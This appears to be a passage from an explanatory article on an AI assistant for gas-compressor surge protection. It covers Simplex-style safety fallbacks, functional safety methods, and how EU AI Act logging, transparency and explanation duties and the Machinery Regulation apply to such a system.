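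For everyday decisions about saving recycled gas, a thoroughly tested network is the better choice if it makes fewer mistakes, since these mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to count. Surge protection is different because the plant can't cause thousands of real surges to test the network. Misra and colleagues describe an older solution to this problem, called Simplex, in which an unverified controller may run only as long as a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. In the compressor, an automatic controller could open the valve whenever the margin fell below 5 percent, whatever the assistant advised.

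Engineers would then put most of their safety effort into the controller, using the methods of functional safety, the discipline that assesses whether protective equipment will work when needed. Misra and colleagues list several of these methods, including searching systematically for hazards (HAZOP), analyzing the layers of protection (LOPA) and verifying that each safety function is as reliable as required (SIL), and stress that ADMITBench replaces none of them. The controller is much easier to check than a network, but it also needs current data. With the old surge limit, it would open the valve at a flow of 5,250, when the new wheel would already be in surge.

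### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and changed which industrial systems they cover.

For plant equipment, the classification usually depends on whether the assistant is a safety component. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The vendor determines the intended purpose, and according to the Omnibus, systems intended only for user assistance or performance optimisation don't have a safety function. A vendor who sells the compressor assistant for saving gas may therefore avoid the first part of the definition. The second part could still apply if bad advice can wreck the machine, which may depend on whether the plant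 has a separate surge controller.

| Use of the assistant | Rules | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of gas, water, heating or electricity (Annex III) | AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product under the laws in Annex I, Section A, if the product needs third-party assessment | AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery that needs third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | By 2 August 2028 |
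| Optimisation or user assistance whose failure endangers nobody | No high-risk duties as a safety component | – |

A vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design.

Logging is the duty closest to an audit. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with traceability appropriate to their purpose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of these logs, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and monitor the system's operation. These purposes all concern what the system does in use, so a single network that logs its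 inputs, outputs and version could probably comply without anyone knowing which source its advice came from.

Article 13 covers the information that vendors must give deployers, the organisations that use a system. The 2021 draft, which Siemens quotes, required high-risk systems to operate transparently enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The adopted article has the same aim. An operator can interpret advice about a valve without tracing each recommendation to a training file if they know what the assistant is for, which gases and speeds the vendor tested, and how often it fails.

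The right to explanation gives a maintenance engineer no claim against a vendor. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it lets people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. It covers only systems listed in Annex III and, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out, excludes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An assistant for a compressor in a gas network could therefore be subject to the logging duty but exempt from the right to explanation. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III start only in December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

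The European Union has moved the requirements for machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules, including its logging rule. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The added requirements must apply by August 2028, and until the Commission adopts them, vendors can't know exactly which records they will have to keep.

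None of these provisions requires a vendor to attribute a recommendation to training sources. Some engineers read Article 12 more broadly. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, links the duty to identify risks with keeping track of training runs and giving every data set a unique identifier. This is an interpretation of the law, and a list of the data sets used in training doesn't show which of them influenced the advice. But such records would make the compressor audit much easier to finish. With the exact training files and settings on record, the vendor could repeat the training without the old manual and see whether the network still advises leaving the valve closed.
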